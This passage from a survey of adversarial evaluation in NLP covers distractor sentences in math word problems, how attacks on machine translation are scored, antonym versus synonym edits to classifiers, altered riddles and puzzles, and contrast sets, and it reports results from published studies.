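A distractor sentence meant to suit every problem may be irrelevant in one and arguably relevant in another. In one problem, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and earns the money back in ten months, so her monthly revenue must be 2,500 + 1,500 = $4,000. When advice to save 20% of earnings was added to the end of the problem, DeepSeek V3 answered $4,625, which is 2,500/0.8 + 1,500, apparently on the assumption that Kim sets aside a fifth of her profit and repays the cost of the store with the rest.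 That reading is strained but not absurd, because the problem is about earnings. The same advice could not be a condition in a question about the function 2x² − ln x.

The question about 175 isn't irrelevant either, since it suggests an answer. On a geometry problem whose answer is 61, R1 reached contradictions in its working and then answered 175, because "the problem suggests the answer could be around 175". The example is valid by the label test because the hint doesn't change the length of a triangle's side. But R1 followed a false hint, which is a different weakness from being distracted. Only the fact about cats is plainly irrelevant to every problem, and it was the one that had no effect on R1.

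*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests directly whether unclear relevance explains the models' errors. Apple had not released Mirzadeh and colleagues' problems with useless remarks, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new remarks for 945 problems. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as the models in the original study, where GPT-4o had fallen from 94.9% to 63.0%. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 judge whether each remark was truly irrelevant, and it approved only 117. On those 117 problems, the models lost between zero and two percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

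Some of the remarks clearly deserved to be rejected. One said that a review had reduced three of a basketball player's baskets from three points to two, which changes the total. Other rejections are harder to justify. GPT-5.5 rejected "though last month they were on sale for €12 each" but accepted "In February, Luis had taken 3 unpaid days off" in a problem about a later month. Both remarks concern a period that the question doesn't ask about, and most people would probably ignore them.

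Using a language model as judge weakens the conclusion. If models wrongly tend to think that last month's price matters, they will get that problem wrong as solvers and reject it as judges. The filter would then remove real errors along with the bad questions, and the drop in accuracy would disappear whichever had caused it. When Opus 4.6 was the judge, it approved 36% of the remarks instead of 12%, and the two judges agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.32), although the loss of accuracy was again indistinguishable from zero. The study shows that much of the original drop came from remarks whose relevance a model could question, but not that a person would question it. Testing that would require giving people the altered problems to solve, as Jia and Liang did with their paragraphs.

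By that standard the kiwi problem looks valid, because the question asks how many kiwis Oliver has, and small ones still count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* defends the other reading, arguing that nobody would mention the small fruit without a reason. But school tests often include details that pupils should ignore, and a pupil who answered 185 would probably lose the mark.

More natural distractors make this problem worse. *DAGGER* (2026) describes a set of Bangla problems whose distractors mention people and events already in the problem, so a model can't discard them merely as off-topic. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) instructs GPT-4o to write a remark that "seems relevant" but does not affect the mathematics. The more relevant a remark seems, the more likely it is to affect the mathematics.

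### Distractors whose irrelevance is certain

Some researchers generate problems from a formal structure so that they don't have to judge how a reader would interpret the added sentence. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) represents each mathematics problem as a graph with arrows from each quantity to the quantities calculated from it. A distractor is a quantity with no path to the answer, so it can't affect the result. Models still made more errors as the number of distractors increased. The error rate followed a rough power law (doubling the number of distractors multiplied it by a constant factor) and rose faster for problems that needed more steps. The distractors led models both to choose the wrong steps and to make arithmetic mistakes.

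Formal logic offers a similar guarantee, because whether an extra statement changes what follows from the others is a matter of proof. *QMFOL* (2026) reports the accuracy of several models on sets of 576 logic tasks, with up to 20 distractors:

| Model | No distractors | 20 distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.65% | 98.78% |
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning setting) | 98.09% | 96.35% |
| Claude-S-4-6 | 85.94% | 76.56% |

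With the distractors, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved five fewer tasks and the Claude model solved 54 fewer. Ambiguity might explain the errors on the school problems, but it can't explain the Claude model's errors here. The cause may still not be distraction in Jia and Liang's sense, because 20 extra statements also make the text longer, and a model might do worse on any longer text. The distractors also turned some wrong answers into right ones, though more answers went from right to wrong.

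Training a model to reason at length does not reliably protect it from distractors. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open-weight models on four-step deductions while adding more and more irrelevant rules. Most models remained stable with 32 irrelevant rules, and two reasoning models, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and gpt-oss:20b, made no mistakes with 128. But a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, also a reasoning model, fell to 65% accuracy with 64.

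*Lost in the Noise* (2026) looks for the cause of a small reasoning model's errors by measuring attention, the weight the model gives to each earlier token as it writes. The researchers gave it simple arithmetic problems, such as counting a cat and a dog, with an added sentence about the probability that the animals have certain weights. The model gave far more attention to the added sentence when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This resembles the way the 2017 models took their wrong answers from the distractor, but attention alone doesn't show whether the model mistook the sentence for something it needed or attended to it more while trying to make sense of it.

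## Machine translation: validity when there is no fixed label

A distractor sentence is meant to leave the correct answer unchanged, so researchers can count any other answer as an error. But most sentences have several good translations, and an edit that changes a sentence's meaning also changes the right translation. Researchers therefore cannot use label invariance to decide whether a new translation is an error.

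*A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with an earlier attack that changed "Two man are playing on the street corner" to "Two man are playing frisbee in the park". The German translation then described a park instead of a street corner, so the output was very different, but the system had made no mistake. *Adversarial Gain* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) cites a published "success" in which the attack got the German words for "dog" and "sits" into the translation by adding a dog that sits to the English sentence.

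### Preserve the source, destroy the translation

*On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposes that an adversarial example should preserve the meaning of the source text but destroy that meaning in the translation. If the original and altered sentences mean the same thing, their translations should too, so a drastically different translation is the model's error.

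To turn this into a score, let x be the original sentence, x′ the altered one, y a reference translation of x, and f(x) and f(x′) the model's translations. Two similarity scores run from 0 to 1. The source similarity s_src(x, x′) compares the two source sentences, and the target similarity s_tgt compares a translation with the reference y. The relative loss of target quality is

d_tgt = [s_tgt(y, f(x)) − s_tgt(y, f(x′))] / s_tgt(y, f(x)),

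or 0 if the translation of x′ scores at least as well as the translation of x. Dividing by the original score makes results comparable between easy and difficult language pairs. The attack succeeds if

S = s_src(x, x′) + d_tgt > 1.

This is the same as d_tgt > 1 − s_src(x, x′), so the translation has lost more than the source has changed. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both scores and using the sum S only where a single number is needed.

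Their example of a bad attack changes "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly". Suppose people rate similarity of meaning from 0 to 5, and we divide by 5. They give the two English sentences a 1 ("The topic is the same but the meaning is different"), so the source similarity is 0.2. They give the original translation a 4 against the reference and the new one a 1. The relative loss is then (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75, and S = 0.2 + 0.75 = 0.95. The attack fails because the source changed by 0.8, which is more than the translation's relative loss of 0.75. If the attacker had only misspelled "adversarial", with a source similarity of 0.8 and the same loss, S would be 1.55.

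In effect, the rule uses the change in the source to estimate how far a correct translation should move from the old reference. Only a loss beyond that estimate counts against the model.

### Why character overlap did best

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so Michel and colleagues looked for an automatic substitute among three measures of translation quality. BLEU counts the sequences of whole words that two texts share. METEOR also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches. ChrF counts shared sequences of characters.

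Raters compared 900 French sentences with altered versions, and 1,200 English translations with their references. Two people rated each pair, and a third settled any disagreement. The correlations with their ratings were:

| Texts | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French sources, original and altered | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English references and translations | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

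BLEU counts a misspelled word as a different word, while chrF still matches most of its character sequences. A third of the French alterations were misspellings, which helped chrF. But chrF also had the highest correlation on sentences whose words had been swapped for similar ones (0.606, against 0.584 for METEOR), so misspellings explain only part of its advantage. In English, where METEOR has a good list of synonyms, the difference between chrF and METEOR was not statistically significant.

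chrF was the best of the three measures, but it is still rough. Its correlation of 0.586 with the ratings means that it accounts for about a third of their variation. For misspelled sentences alone the correlation was 0.383, although this may be only because the ratings of those sentences varied less.

### What the constrained attacks achieved

Michel and colleagues then attacked systems that translate Czech, German and French into English. Each attack replaced three words per sentence, using the model's internal calculations to find the most damaging choices. The unconstrained attack could use any word. The second attack could use only the ten nearest neighbours of the original word among the model's own word vectors. The third swapped letters inside a word, as in "Puorquoi" for "Pourquoi", to produce a string outside the model's vocabulary. For French, on an older kind of network that works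 with whole words, the average scores in chrF were:

| Attack | Source similarity | Relative loss of target quality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| Letter swaps | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

In tests on twelve combinations of language and model, the sum of source preservation and damage to the translation averaged above 1 in all twelve for letter swaps, in one for the unconstrained attack and in none for nearest neighbours. Restricting the attack to neighbouring words preserved more of the source, but in ten of the twelve cases it reduced the damage by even more, so the sum fell. The ranking of the two constrained attacks also depends partly on the measure. With METEOR, nearest neighbours preserved the Czech and German sources better than letter swaps did.

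The most practical argument for the criterion comes from training. Michel and colleagues trained models on altered sentences paired with the original reference translations. For French, training on letter swaps cut the loss under that attack from 23.6% to 15.7% and barely changed the score on ordinary text (from 55.67 to 55.60). Training on unconstrained swaps lowered the ordinary score to 53.39 and made the model slightly more vulnerable to letter swaps, probably because many of the altered sentences no longer matched the meaning of their paired translations.

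Newer systems handle misspellings much better. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, swapped letters at random and estimated how much translation quality would fall if every word contained a swap. From French to English, a conventional model would lose 66 points on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, and GPT-3.5 would lose about 6, although the two scored almost the same on clean text. An attacker who chose the swaps would probably do more damage.

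### When a correct translation counts as a failure

A graded definition can make use of edits that change the meaning slightly, which an all-or-nothing rule would have to accept or discard. However, the two scores can offset each other. If the source similarity is 0.99, a loss of just over 1% in the translation counts as a success. A loss of more than 80% still counts when the similarity is only 0.2, even though the two sources then have quite different meanings. *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2022) restates the criterion with a separate minimum for each side. This prevents the scores from offsetting each other but again requires choosing a similarity threshold.

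The measures can also be wrong, as an example from Michel and colleagues shows. An attack misspelled two words of "C'était en Juillet 1969", but any French reader would still understand the sentence. The translation changed from "This was in July 1969." to "This is. in 1969.", losing the month. Yet the source similarity under chrF was only 0.54. chrF also showed no loss in the translation, because the reference begins with "This is". The paper lists the attack as unsuccessful, but most people would say it succeeded.

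The opposite error is more serious, because it counts a correct translation as a model failure. Take the earlier sentence "This film is now worth seeing" and change "now" to "not". The two versions have a chrF similarity of about 0.83. Suppose a perfect translator renders the first as "Ce film vaut maintenant la peine d'être vu", exactly matching the reference, and the second as "Ce film ne vaut pas la peine d'être vu". The second translation scores about 0.57 against the old reference, a relative loss of 0.43, so S = 0.83 + 0.43 = 1.26 and the attack counts as a success.

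This also happens with real systems. *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a Chinese sentence that credited new technologies with the development of several regions. The altered version credited high-level leadership instead, and the model translated the change correctly. The translation's BLEU score against the old reference fell from 39.20 to 2.86, while the two Chinese sentences scored 61.34 against each other. If BLEU were used to measure similarity in both languages, S would be 0.61 + 0.93 = 1.54.

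Random noise can score well because of the same weakness. Zou and colleagues divide the relative loss by the change in the source instead of adding the two scores. The dividing line is the same, because the ratio exceeds 1 exactly when S does. Against an English-to-German system, random noise had a ratio of 6.9 and their own attack had 2.7. But people rated the noise 2.39 out of 5 for preserving meaning, compared with 3.79 for the attack. The automatic measure had scored the noisy sentences as 0.949 similar to the originals, so Zou and colleagues had to exclude the noise by hand.

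Dividing also exaggerates the effect of very small changes to the input. Henderson and colleagues had earlier proposed a ratio of this kind, the change in the output divided by the change in the input, which needs no reference translation. They tested it on summaries of news stories. In one case their sentence encoder found almost no difference between the two inputs, and the ratio came to 4,693.82. The size of that figure depends mostly on the small constant they added to avoid dividing by zero. They sensibly decide which ratios are unusual by comparing them with the ratios between pairs of ordinary, unaltered texts, which averaged 2.17, against 134.62 for the attacks.

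Michel and colleagues' criterion also misses errors in which the translation stays the same even though the meaning of the source has changed. Zhang and colleagues report that in October 2020, Google Translate gave the same Chinese sentence, that Biden had just won the election, for an English sentence saying he had won and for one saying he had lost. The second translation is wrong, but it matches the reference for the first sentence as well as the first translation does, so the relative loss is 0 and S can't exceed 1.

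### Comparing each translation with its own source

Most of these errors arise because the score compares the new translation with a reference for the old sentence. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by translating the output back into the source language with a second system, g, and comparing the result with the sentence that went in. If sim is a similarity score such as BLEU, the effect of an attack is

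E = sim(x, g(f(x))) − sim(x′, g(f(x′))).

A large E means the round trip preserves the altered sentence much less well than the original. Since x′ is compared only with its own reconstruction, x′ may mean something different from x.

But the second system may be the one that failed. Lai and colleagues show a Chinese sentence with "huge" changed to "light". The first system translated it well, but the second garbled the translation when turning it back into Chinese. They therefore add another round trip that starts from the translation, and accept an example only if the translation comes back fairly well preserved, which suggests that the second system can handle it. Since this trip also passes through the system under attack, the check may discard some genuine errors.

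Later attacks have adopted parts of Michel and colleagues' framework. *TransFool* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023) reports the relative losses in BLEU and chrF, as does *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) for its attack on translation. But *TransFool* reports source similarity separately instead of using Michel and colleagues' sum, and it counts an attack as successful whenever the BLEU score falls below half its original value, however much the source has changed.

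In one showcase example, Sadrizadeh and colleagues change "Oregon" to "Quebec" in a sentence about a state enlisting 5,000 drivers. The French translation then leaves out the enlisting, which is a real error. But the altered sentence is about a different place, so it doesn't preserve the original meaning. Sadrizadeh and colleagues reasonably argue that a good system should cope with a changed name, but this is a different requirement from the one Michel and colleagues set, and testing it requires a reference translation with the new name in it.

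More recent work on difficult test sentences makes preserving the source a secondary aim. Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained a language model to rewrite English sentences so that translation systems handle them badly. A separate model estimates the quality of each translation from the rewritten sentence, without a reference translation. The rewriter gets a small reward if its sentence's similarity to the original is above 0.70 and a small penalty otherwise. An earlier version gave more reward for greater similarity, but the rewriter then made only minimal edits.

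The rewrites lowered the average estimated quality of Italian translations from 0.63 to 0.48, and human judges confirmed a substantial drop for German, a language not used in training. Because each translation is judged against its own source, a rewrite can be valid even if its meaning differs from the original's, but the result then depends on the quality estimator. Another rewriter was trained against an estimator that predicts difficulty from the English alone. This estimator rated its sentences as harder, but the systems translated them slightly better than the originals, at 0.66. When trained for too long, the rewriter also began to repeat phrases that earned a high reward. In one late version, the pair "high high" appeared 1,965 times.

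## Antonym swaps that the model fails to notice

An obstinate adversarial example is an input edited so that the correct label changes but the model's prediction does not. Google Translate made a similar error when it gave the same Chinese sentence for a Biden victory and a Biden defeat. Most attacks on text classifiers can't find such errors because they look for changed predictions. Researchers disagree about whether to call these inputs "adversarial", but models often make these errors, and there is some evidence that training a model to resist synonym swaps makes them more common.

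### One word changed to its opposite

In their experiments, Chen and colleagues let the attacker replace any number of words with synonyms to find a fickle example, but only one word with an antonym to find an obstinate one. They presumably set this limit because a second antonym could cancel the first.

One example comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether a second sentence follows from a first. The first sentence was "But employers are still driving, and that's all that counts." BERT correctly predicted, with 99.3% confidence, that "Employers have continued to operate motor vehicles, and that's all that matters" follows from it. The synonym attack changed "employers" to "employer" in the first sentence and "continued" to "incessant" in the second. BERT's prediction changed to "neutral", meaning that the first sentence leaves the question open. The antonym attack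 instead changed "Employers" to "employee" in the second sentence. The first sentence gives no information about employees, so "neutral" was now correct, but BERT kept its original prediction with 99.5% confidence.

In another example, BERT had to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. It correctly classified "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" as a duplicate of a similar question about the main difference. Replacing "digital" with "digitized" changed the prediction. Replacing "difference" with "sameness" did not, and BERT's confidence that the questions were duplicates rose from 92.2% to 97.6%.

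### Why a distance forces a choice

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied the same two errors in image classifiers. They argue that a defence based on distance can't prevent both unless the distance fits the labels. A distance is aligned with the oracle O, which gives the correct label of any input, if every input with the same label as x is closer to x than every input with a different label. That is, for any x₁ and x₂,

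if O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x), then dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

If the distance is misaligned, then for some x there is an x₂ with a different label that is at least as close to x as some x₁ with the same label. Suppose a developer trains the model to keep its prediction for everything within ε of x. If ε is too small to reach x₁, the model may get x₁ wrong, which is a fickle error. If ε is large enough to reach x₁, it also reaches x₂, and the model will get x₂ wrong, which is an obstinate error.

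The review "The staff were kind" shows how this works in text. Turning "kind" into "unkind" takes two character edits, and turning it into "nice" takes three. Suppose a model correctly calls the original positive and has a guarantee that its prediction stays the same for up to k edits:

| Guarantee | "The staff were nice" | "The staff were unkind" |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | Not covered, may be wrong | Not covered, may be right |
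| k = 2 | Not covered, may be wrong | Covered, certainly wrong |
| k = 3 | Covered, certainly right | Covered, certainly wrong |

No value of k protects "nice" without making the model wrong about "unkind". This limits what a guarantee of this form can achieve, but a model could still get every version right. Its guarantee could not extend beyond one edit, because its prediction has to change at two.

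A better distance would remove the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfectly aligned one is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance, a new film review would always be closest to a labelled example of its own class, so a developer could classify every review correctly using only one labelled example of each class. Imperfect distances can still be useful, as long as nobody assumes that a small distance guarantees the same label.

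They tested the argument on handwritten digits, altering images of one digit to resemble another and asking 40 people to label the results. One classifier came with a proof that it would keep the original label on at least 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. One of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand within that limit, and the classifier agreed with the human labels on only 12% of them. The proof was correct, but it covered only the original labels, which no longer matched the digits people saw.

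Robust training also seemed to make classifiers agree with people less often. An ordinary classifier agreed with people on 51% of the digits whose label had changed after automatic alteration within the same limit, while five classifiers built to be robust agreed on between 8% and 27%.

### Training against synonyms

Chen and colleagues looked for the same effect in text. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, with SAFER, which randomly replaces words with synonyms during training so that the model learns to ignore such changes. Words counted as synonyms if their vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The antonyms for the attack came from WordNet.

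On natural language inference, SAFER cut the synonym attack's success rate against RoBERTa from about 31% to 10%, while the antonym attack's success rate rose from about 56% to 67%. Against BERT, the antonym attack's success rate rose less, from about 57% to 63%. On the duplicate questions, it rose by five or six points for both models.

Their remedy, Balanced Adversarial Training, uses both kinds of edit. For each training text x, a program makes a synonym version x_f and an antonym version x_o. In the more successful of two variants, the training penalty includes the term

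max(0, d(x, x_f) + m − d(x, x_o)),

where d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts and m is a margin. The term is zero only if the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version by at least m. In effect, the method tries to bring the model's own distance closer to alignment. The results for RoBERTa on natural language inference, along with those for A2T, a more traditional method that trains on successful synonym attacks, were:

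| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pairs | Synonym attack success | Antonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| A2T | 87.0% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| Balanced | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

Balanced training helped a lot against antonym swaps but only a little against synonym swaps, so a developer concerned mainly with synonym attacks would still choose SAFER. Balanced training was also tested on the same kind of antonym swap used in training. The models may therefore have learned to respond to WordNet's antonyms without getting better at detecting other changes of meaning, much as Jia and Liang's retrained model had learned to ignore the last sentence.

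The trade-off was also less general than the theory might suggest. Chen and colleagues say that both SAFER and A2T left models more vulnerable to obstinate examples, but their results for A2T don't consistently support this. For BERT on the duplicate questions, A2T reduced the success rate of both attacks, from 21.2% to 14.7% for synonyms and from 44.9% to 36.3% for antonyms. They also tried adding or removing a negation, such as changing "can" to "can't". SAFER made this attack more successful on the duplicate questions but had no significant effect on natural language inference.

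### Did the antonyms change the correct label?

All the antonym results assume that replacing a word with its opposite changes the correct label. Chen and colleagues admit that this isn't always so. In their example, "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" implies "we should have some outdoor activities", and it still does if "great" becomes "bad". To limit the problem, they left out neutral sentence pairs and non-duplicate question pairs, since an antonym would rarely change those labels. They found that antonyms change the meaning "most of the time", but they don't report asking anyone to label the altered texts.

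The contradiction pairs, which stayed in the test, look especially doubtful. Suppose one sentence says that a shop stayed open all night and the other says "The small shop closed at noon." Changing "small" to "large" leaves the contradiction intact, so a model that keeps its prediction is right, but the attack would count this as a success. The synonym attacks have the same fault in reverse, since they count correct changes of prediction as errors. The search may even favour antonyms that don't change the correct label, because it looks for a swap that leaves the prediction unchanged.

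Unchecked labels also make the size of the trade-off uncertain. A model that has learned to ignore unimportant changes of wording should keep its prediction more often when an antonym swap doesn't change the correct label. That would be an improvement, but it would also raise the measured success rate of the antonym attack. This probably doesn't explain the whole 11-point rise for RoBERTa, since Tramèr and colleagues found a similar pattern in images with human labels. Without human labels for the text, we can't tell how much of the rise it explains.

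The image study shows how much such a check can matter. Tramèr and colleagues counted a digit as changed only if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new label. By this standard, their automatic method, which could alter each pixel by up to 0.4, changed only 37% of the images. They also require the altered input to have a correct label. The definition for text lacks this condition, which would exclude swaps that leave a sentence meaningless.

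### Rules of language in place of a ball

*The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) directly criticizes the use of distance to define robustness in text. Methods borrowed from image research require the model to make the same prediction throughout a "ball" in the space of word vectors, which contains every point within ε of the original. The ball contains infinitely many points, and almost none of them correspond to a word because the vocabulary is finite. A model can therefore fail the test because of a point that no text could produce.

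Counting only the points that are words solves this problem but leaves two others. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" may both fall inside the ball, and a robust model would then have to give them the same label. The ball also contains only word-for-word replacements, so it may include "the film was nice" as a version of "the movie was good", but not "an enjoyable thriller".

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose testing models with linguistic rules instead. A rule turns a text into a set of new texts that still belong to the task. Their rule for shallow negation, for instance, turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", "a bad film" or "it is false that the movie is good". If p is the model's performance on the task and p′ its performance on the texts produced by the rule, the model is robust to the rule when

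E[p′] ≥ p − τ,

where E is the average over those texts and τ is the permitted loss. The model has to be right about the new texts, whether or not their labels match the original's. Obstinate and fickle errors count equally under this definition.

Small neural networks with about 90% accuracy on ordinary film reviews scored between 40% and 48% on shallow negation, slightly worse than guessing. BERT had the same accuracy on ordinary reviews but scored 79% on negation. Training a convolutional network to be robust throughout a ball of nearby vectors raised its negation score from 38% to between 47% and 50%, depending on the size of the ball. The same training hardly changed a simpler network's score. This robustness did not enable the models to handle negation, but it did not consistently make them worse at it either.

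The rules also have a weakness, because someone has to choose the new label. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska generated test sentences from templates with labels fixed in advance. One template produces sentences like "This comedy movie is not extremely boring", all labeled positive. Many readers would take that as faint praise at best, so some of the models' errors on negation may be reasonable answers. BERT scored a little higher, at 86%, on negated sentences that another group had collected. Experts can also write such edits one at a time, which is slower but avoids templates.

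### Changed problems and current models

Researchers now test large language models for a similar failure by changing a few words in a well-known problem so that its answer is different, then checking whether the model accounts for the change. The clearest sign that the model missed the change is that it gives the original problem's answer. A lower score on the changed problems doesn't prove this, since they may just be harder.

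*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) helps compare the two explanations. Annotators with mathematical training made small edits to 279 competition problems, producing two versions of each with new answers, which a second person checked. The original method still solves the first version but not the second. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94.3% of the originals, 95.0% of the first versions and 78.5% of the second. It evidently noticed the changed numbers but had more trouble when a problem needed a different method.

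In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from a round table of ten, and the probability that they sit next to each other is 1/12. In the altered version, the three are ordered and the second must sit between the first and the third, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reasoned that the three only had to be consecutive and answered 1/12. Such repeats of the original answer were uncommon. They made up only 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors on the harder versions (3% of all the problems) and 14 of GPT-4o's 169 (5%).

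This count is probably too low, because a model can ignore a change without repeating the old answer. When asked for the smallest integer that satisfies an equation, o1-mini sometimes listed every solution, as the original problem had required. Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's wrong solutions and attributed 40% of its errors to methods or assumptions carried over from the original. That estimate is based on a small sample and depends on their judgment.

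In *ReverseMath*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found even fewer repetitions when they reversed problems, giving the old answer and asking for one of the original numbers. Across 20 open-weight models, between 0.2% and 2.9% of responses to the naturally worded versions repeated the old answer. The rate was 5.7% for a cruder version that left the original question in the text beside the new one, but some of those models may have answered the original question by mistake. Every reversed problem also contains the old answer, so a model could copy it without remembering the original problem.

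Puzzles and brainteasers produce much larger drops. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, made small changes to 158 Chinese text problems, mostly at elementary-school level, so that each needed a different solution. In one, two cars that had been driving towards each other now drive in opposite directions, and the question is still when they will meet. Scores fell from 86.1% to 29.9% for OpenAI's o1 and from 86.5% to 22.7% for DeepSeek R1.

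A model might reasonably treat such a change as a typing error and answer the likely intended question. Yan and colleagues tested this by telling the models that the problems were correct and that they should follow the literal wording. The average drop shrank only from 52 to 47 points, although o1's score on the changed problems rose to 41.0%. Telling the models that a problem was correct may also have made them less likely to reply that it had no solution, which was the right answer for 32 of the changed problems.

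Reasoning at length made little difference in that test, but it seemed to help in a later one. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) changed 25 well-known puzzles into 149 variants with new answers. OpenAI's o3 solved 59.7% of the variants and GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, solved 29.5%. Some of the intended answers are debatable. In one variant, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without getting any fur wet, and the solver has to say whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald.

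Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *The Riddle Riddle* that the changed questions have clear answers, because they also put the questions to people. They altered 30 riddles so that no trick was needed, often by using an opposite or removing a negation. "What do you call a fly without wings?" became "What do you call a fly with wings?", and the thing that "has keys but can't open locks" could now open them. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly and 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 human participants did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% correctly, compared with 50.5% of the originals.

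Of the models' errors on the altered riddles, 90.8% involved looking for a trick. These errors make up about 45% of all answers to those riddles (0.493 × 0.908). Memorization seems to have been part of the cause. The better the models could reproduce a riddle from its opening words, the more likely they were to solve it and the less likely they were to solve its altered version.

The comparison with people is a little uneven, because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, while the models had probably seen most of them. A person who knows the original might also answer the altered version too quickly. None of the models used extended reasoning, and the instructions asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered most of the altered riddles correctly, so not all recent models share this failure.

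*MemoReason* (2026) compares how well nine models answer reasoning questions about factual and fictitious documents. On questions whose answers differed between the two, all nine did significantly worse with the fictitious documents. On questions whose answers stayed the same, which serve as a control, only three did. If fictitious documents were just harder to read, scores should have dropped about equally on both kinds of question. The comparison isn't perfect because the two sets contain different questions, but it suggests that models are less likely to answer correctly when the answer conflicts with what they have memorized.

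### Should "adversarial" mean that the label stays the same?

One practical argument for restricting the term to edits that preserve the label is that a tester can copy the answer from the original. If an edit changes the label, someone has to supply a new one, and the antonym attack shows what can go wrong if nobody does. However, synonym attacks need a human check too, because the copied label is often wrong, as it was for many of the reviews altered by BAE.

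A limit on the size of the change separates obstinate examples from ordinary test errors. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the attack is trivial without one, since an attacker who starts from a picture of an 8 could offer any other digit that the model already mistakes for an 8. Fickle examples would be just as easy to find without a limit, because the attacker could offer any other 8 that the model gets wrong. The triviality of unlimited attacks is therefore a good reason to require a small edit, but not to require the same label.

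A stronger argument is that fewer people would benefit from changing a message and keeping the model's verdict than from the reverse. A spammer, for example, needs to keep the message and change the filter's verdict, which calls for a fickle example. But someone could also take a claim that a fact-checking program accepts and change one word to make it false. Chen and colleagues tried something similar with online comments, adding toxic words to see whether a classifier would keep its prediction. The attack succeeded almost every time, and they left it out of their main results because there was no interesting trade-off.

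Zhou and colleagues take a middle position by counting the obstinate case as a misclassification but not as a successful attack. Many studies of changed problems avoid the question by calling their inputs "perturbed" or "modified". The wording is harmless as long as developers still measure these errors. A developer who tested only label-preserving edits would have seen the synonym attack's success against RoBERTa fall by two-thirds and had no reason to check whether the model could still tell employers from employees.

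## Contrast sets and counterfactual data: edits made to change the correct answer

The antonym attack leaves its new labels unchecked. People can avoid this by writing the edits and deciding the new answers themselves. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that dataset creators do this for part of their test set. They call the result a contrast set, which is a group of texts that an expert makes from one test item by small edits, most of which change its correct label.

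Edits that change the correct answer were meant to expose shortcuts that ordinary test sets miss. The people who write a dataset's items have habits that show up in both the training and test items, so a model can do well on the test by learning those habits. In SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the word "cat" almost never occurs in pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. A model that treats "cat" as a sign that the second sentence doesn't follow will rarely be wrong on those pairs, but it will fail if an expert edits a pair about a cat so that the second sentence does follow.

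### A distance left to expert judgement

For an original input x, Gardner and colleagues define the local decision boundary as the set

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε},

which contains every text x′ within a distance ε of x, together with its correct label y′. (They use "boundary" for the whole labelled region, not just the line where the label changes.) A contrast set is any sample from this region, usually chosen so that y′ differs from the original label y.

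The limit on distance is the same as in the image definition of an adversarial example, but here a person labels each edited text instead of copying the original's label. A poor measure of distance therefore does less harm. Even if it counts changing "best" to "worst" as a small edit, the expert who makes the change records the new label.

The definition still needs a distance d and a threshold ε, but Gardner and colleagues don't specify either. They mention attempts to measure distance in text, including the one by Michel and colleagues, but prefer to let experts write a text that is "similar but meaningfully different". As a result, the edits vary a good deal in size, and there is no way to tell whether the two below fall within the same ε. In one film review, the editors changed "extremely tolerant" to "extremely amused" and "quite sick" to "quite happy". In another, they rewrote at least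 four phrases, so that a film whose efforts "add up to so very little" now had a "perfect" premise and "hilarious" gags.

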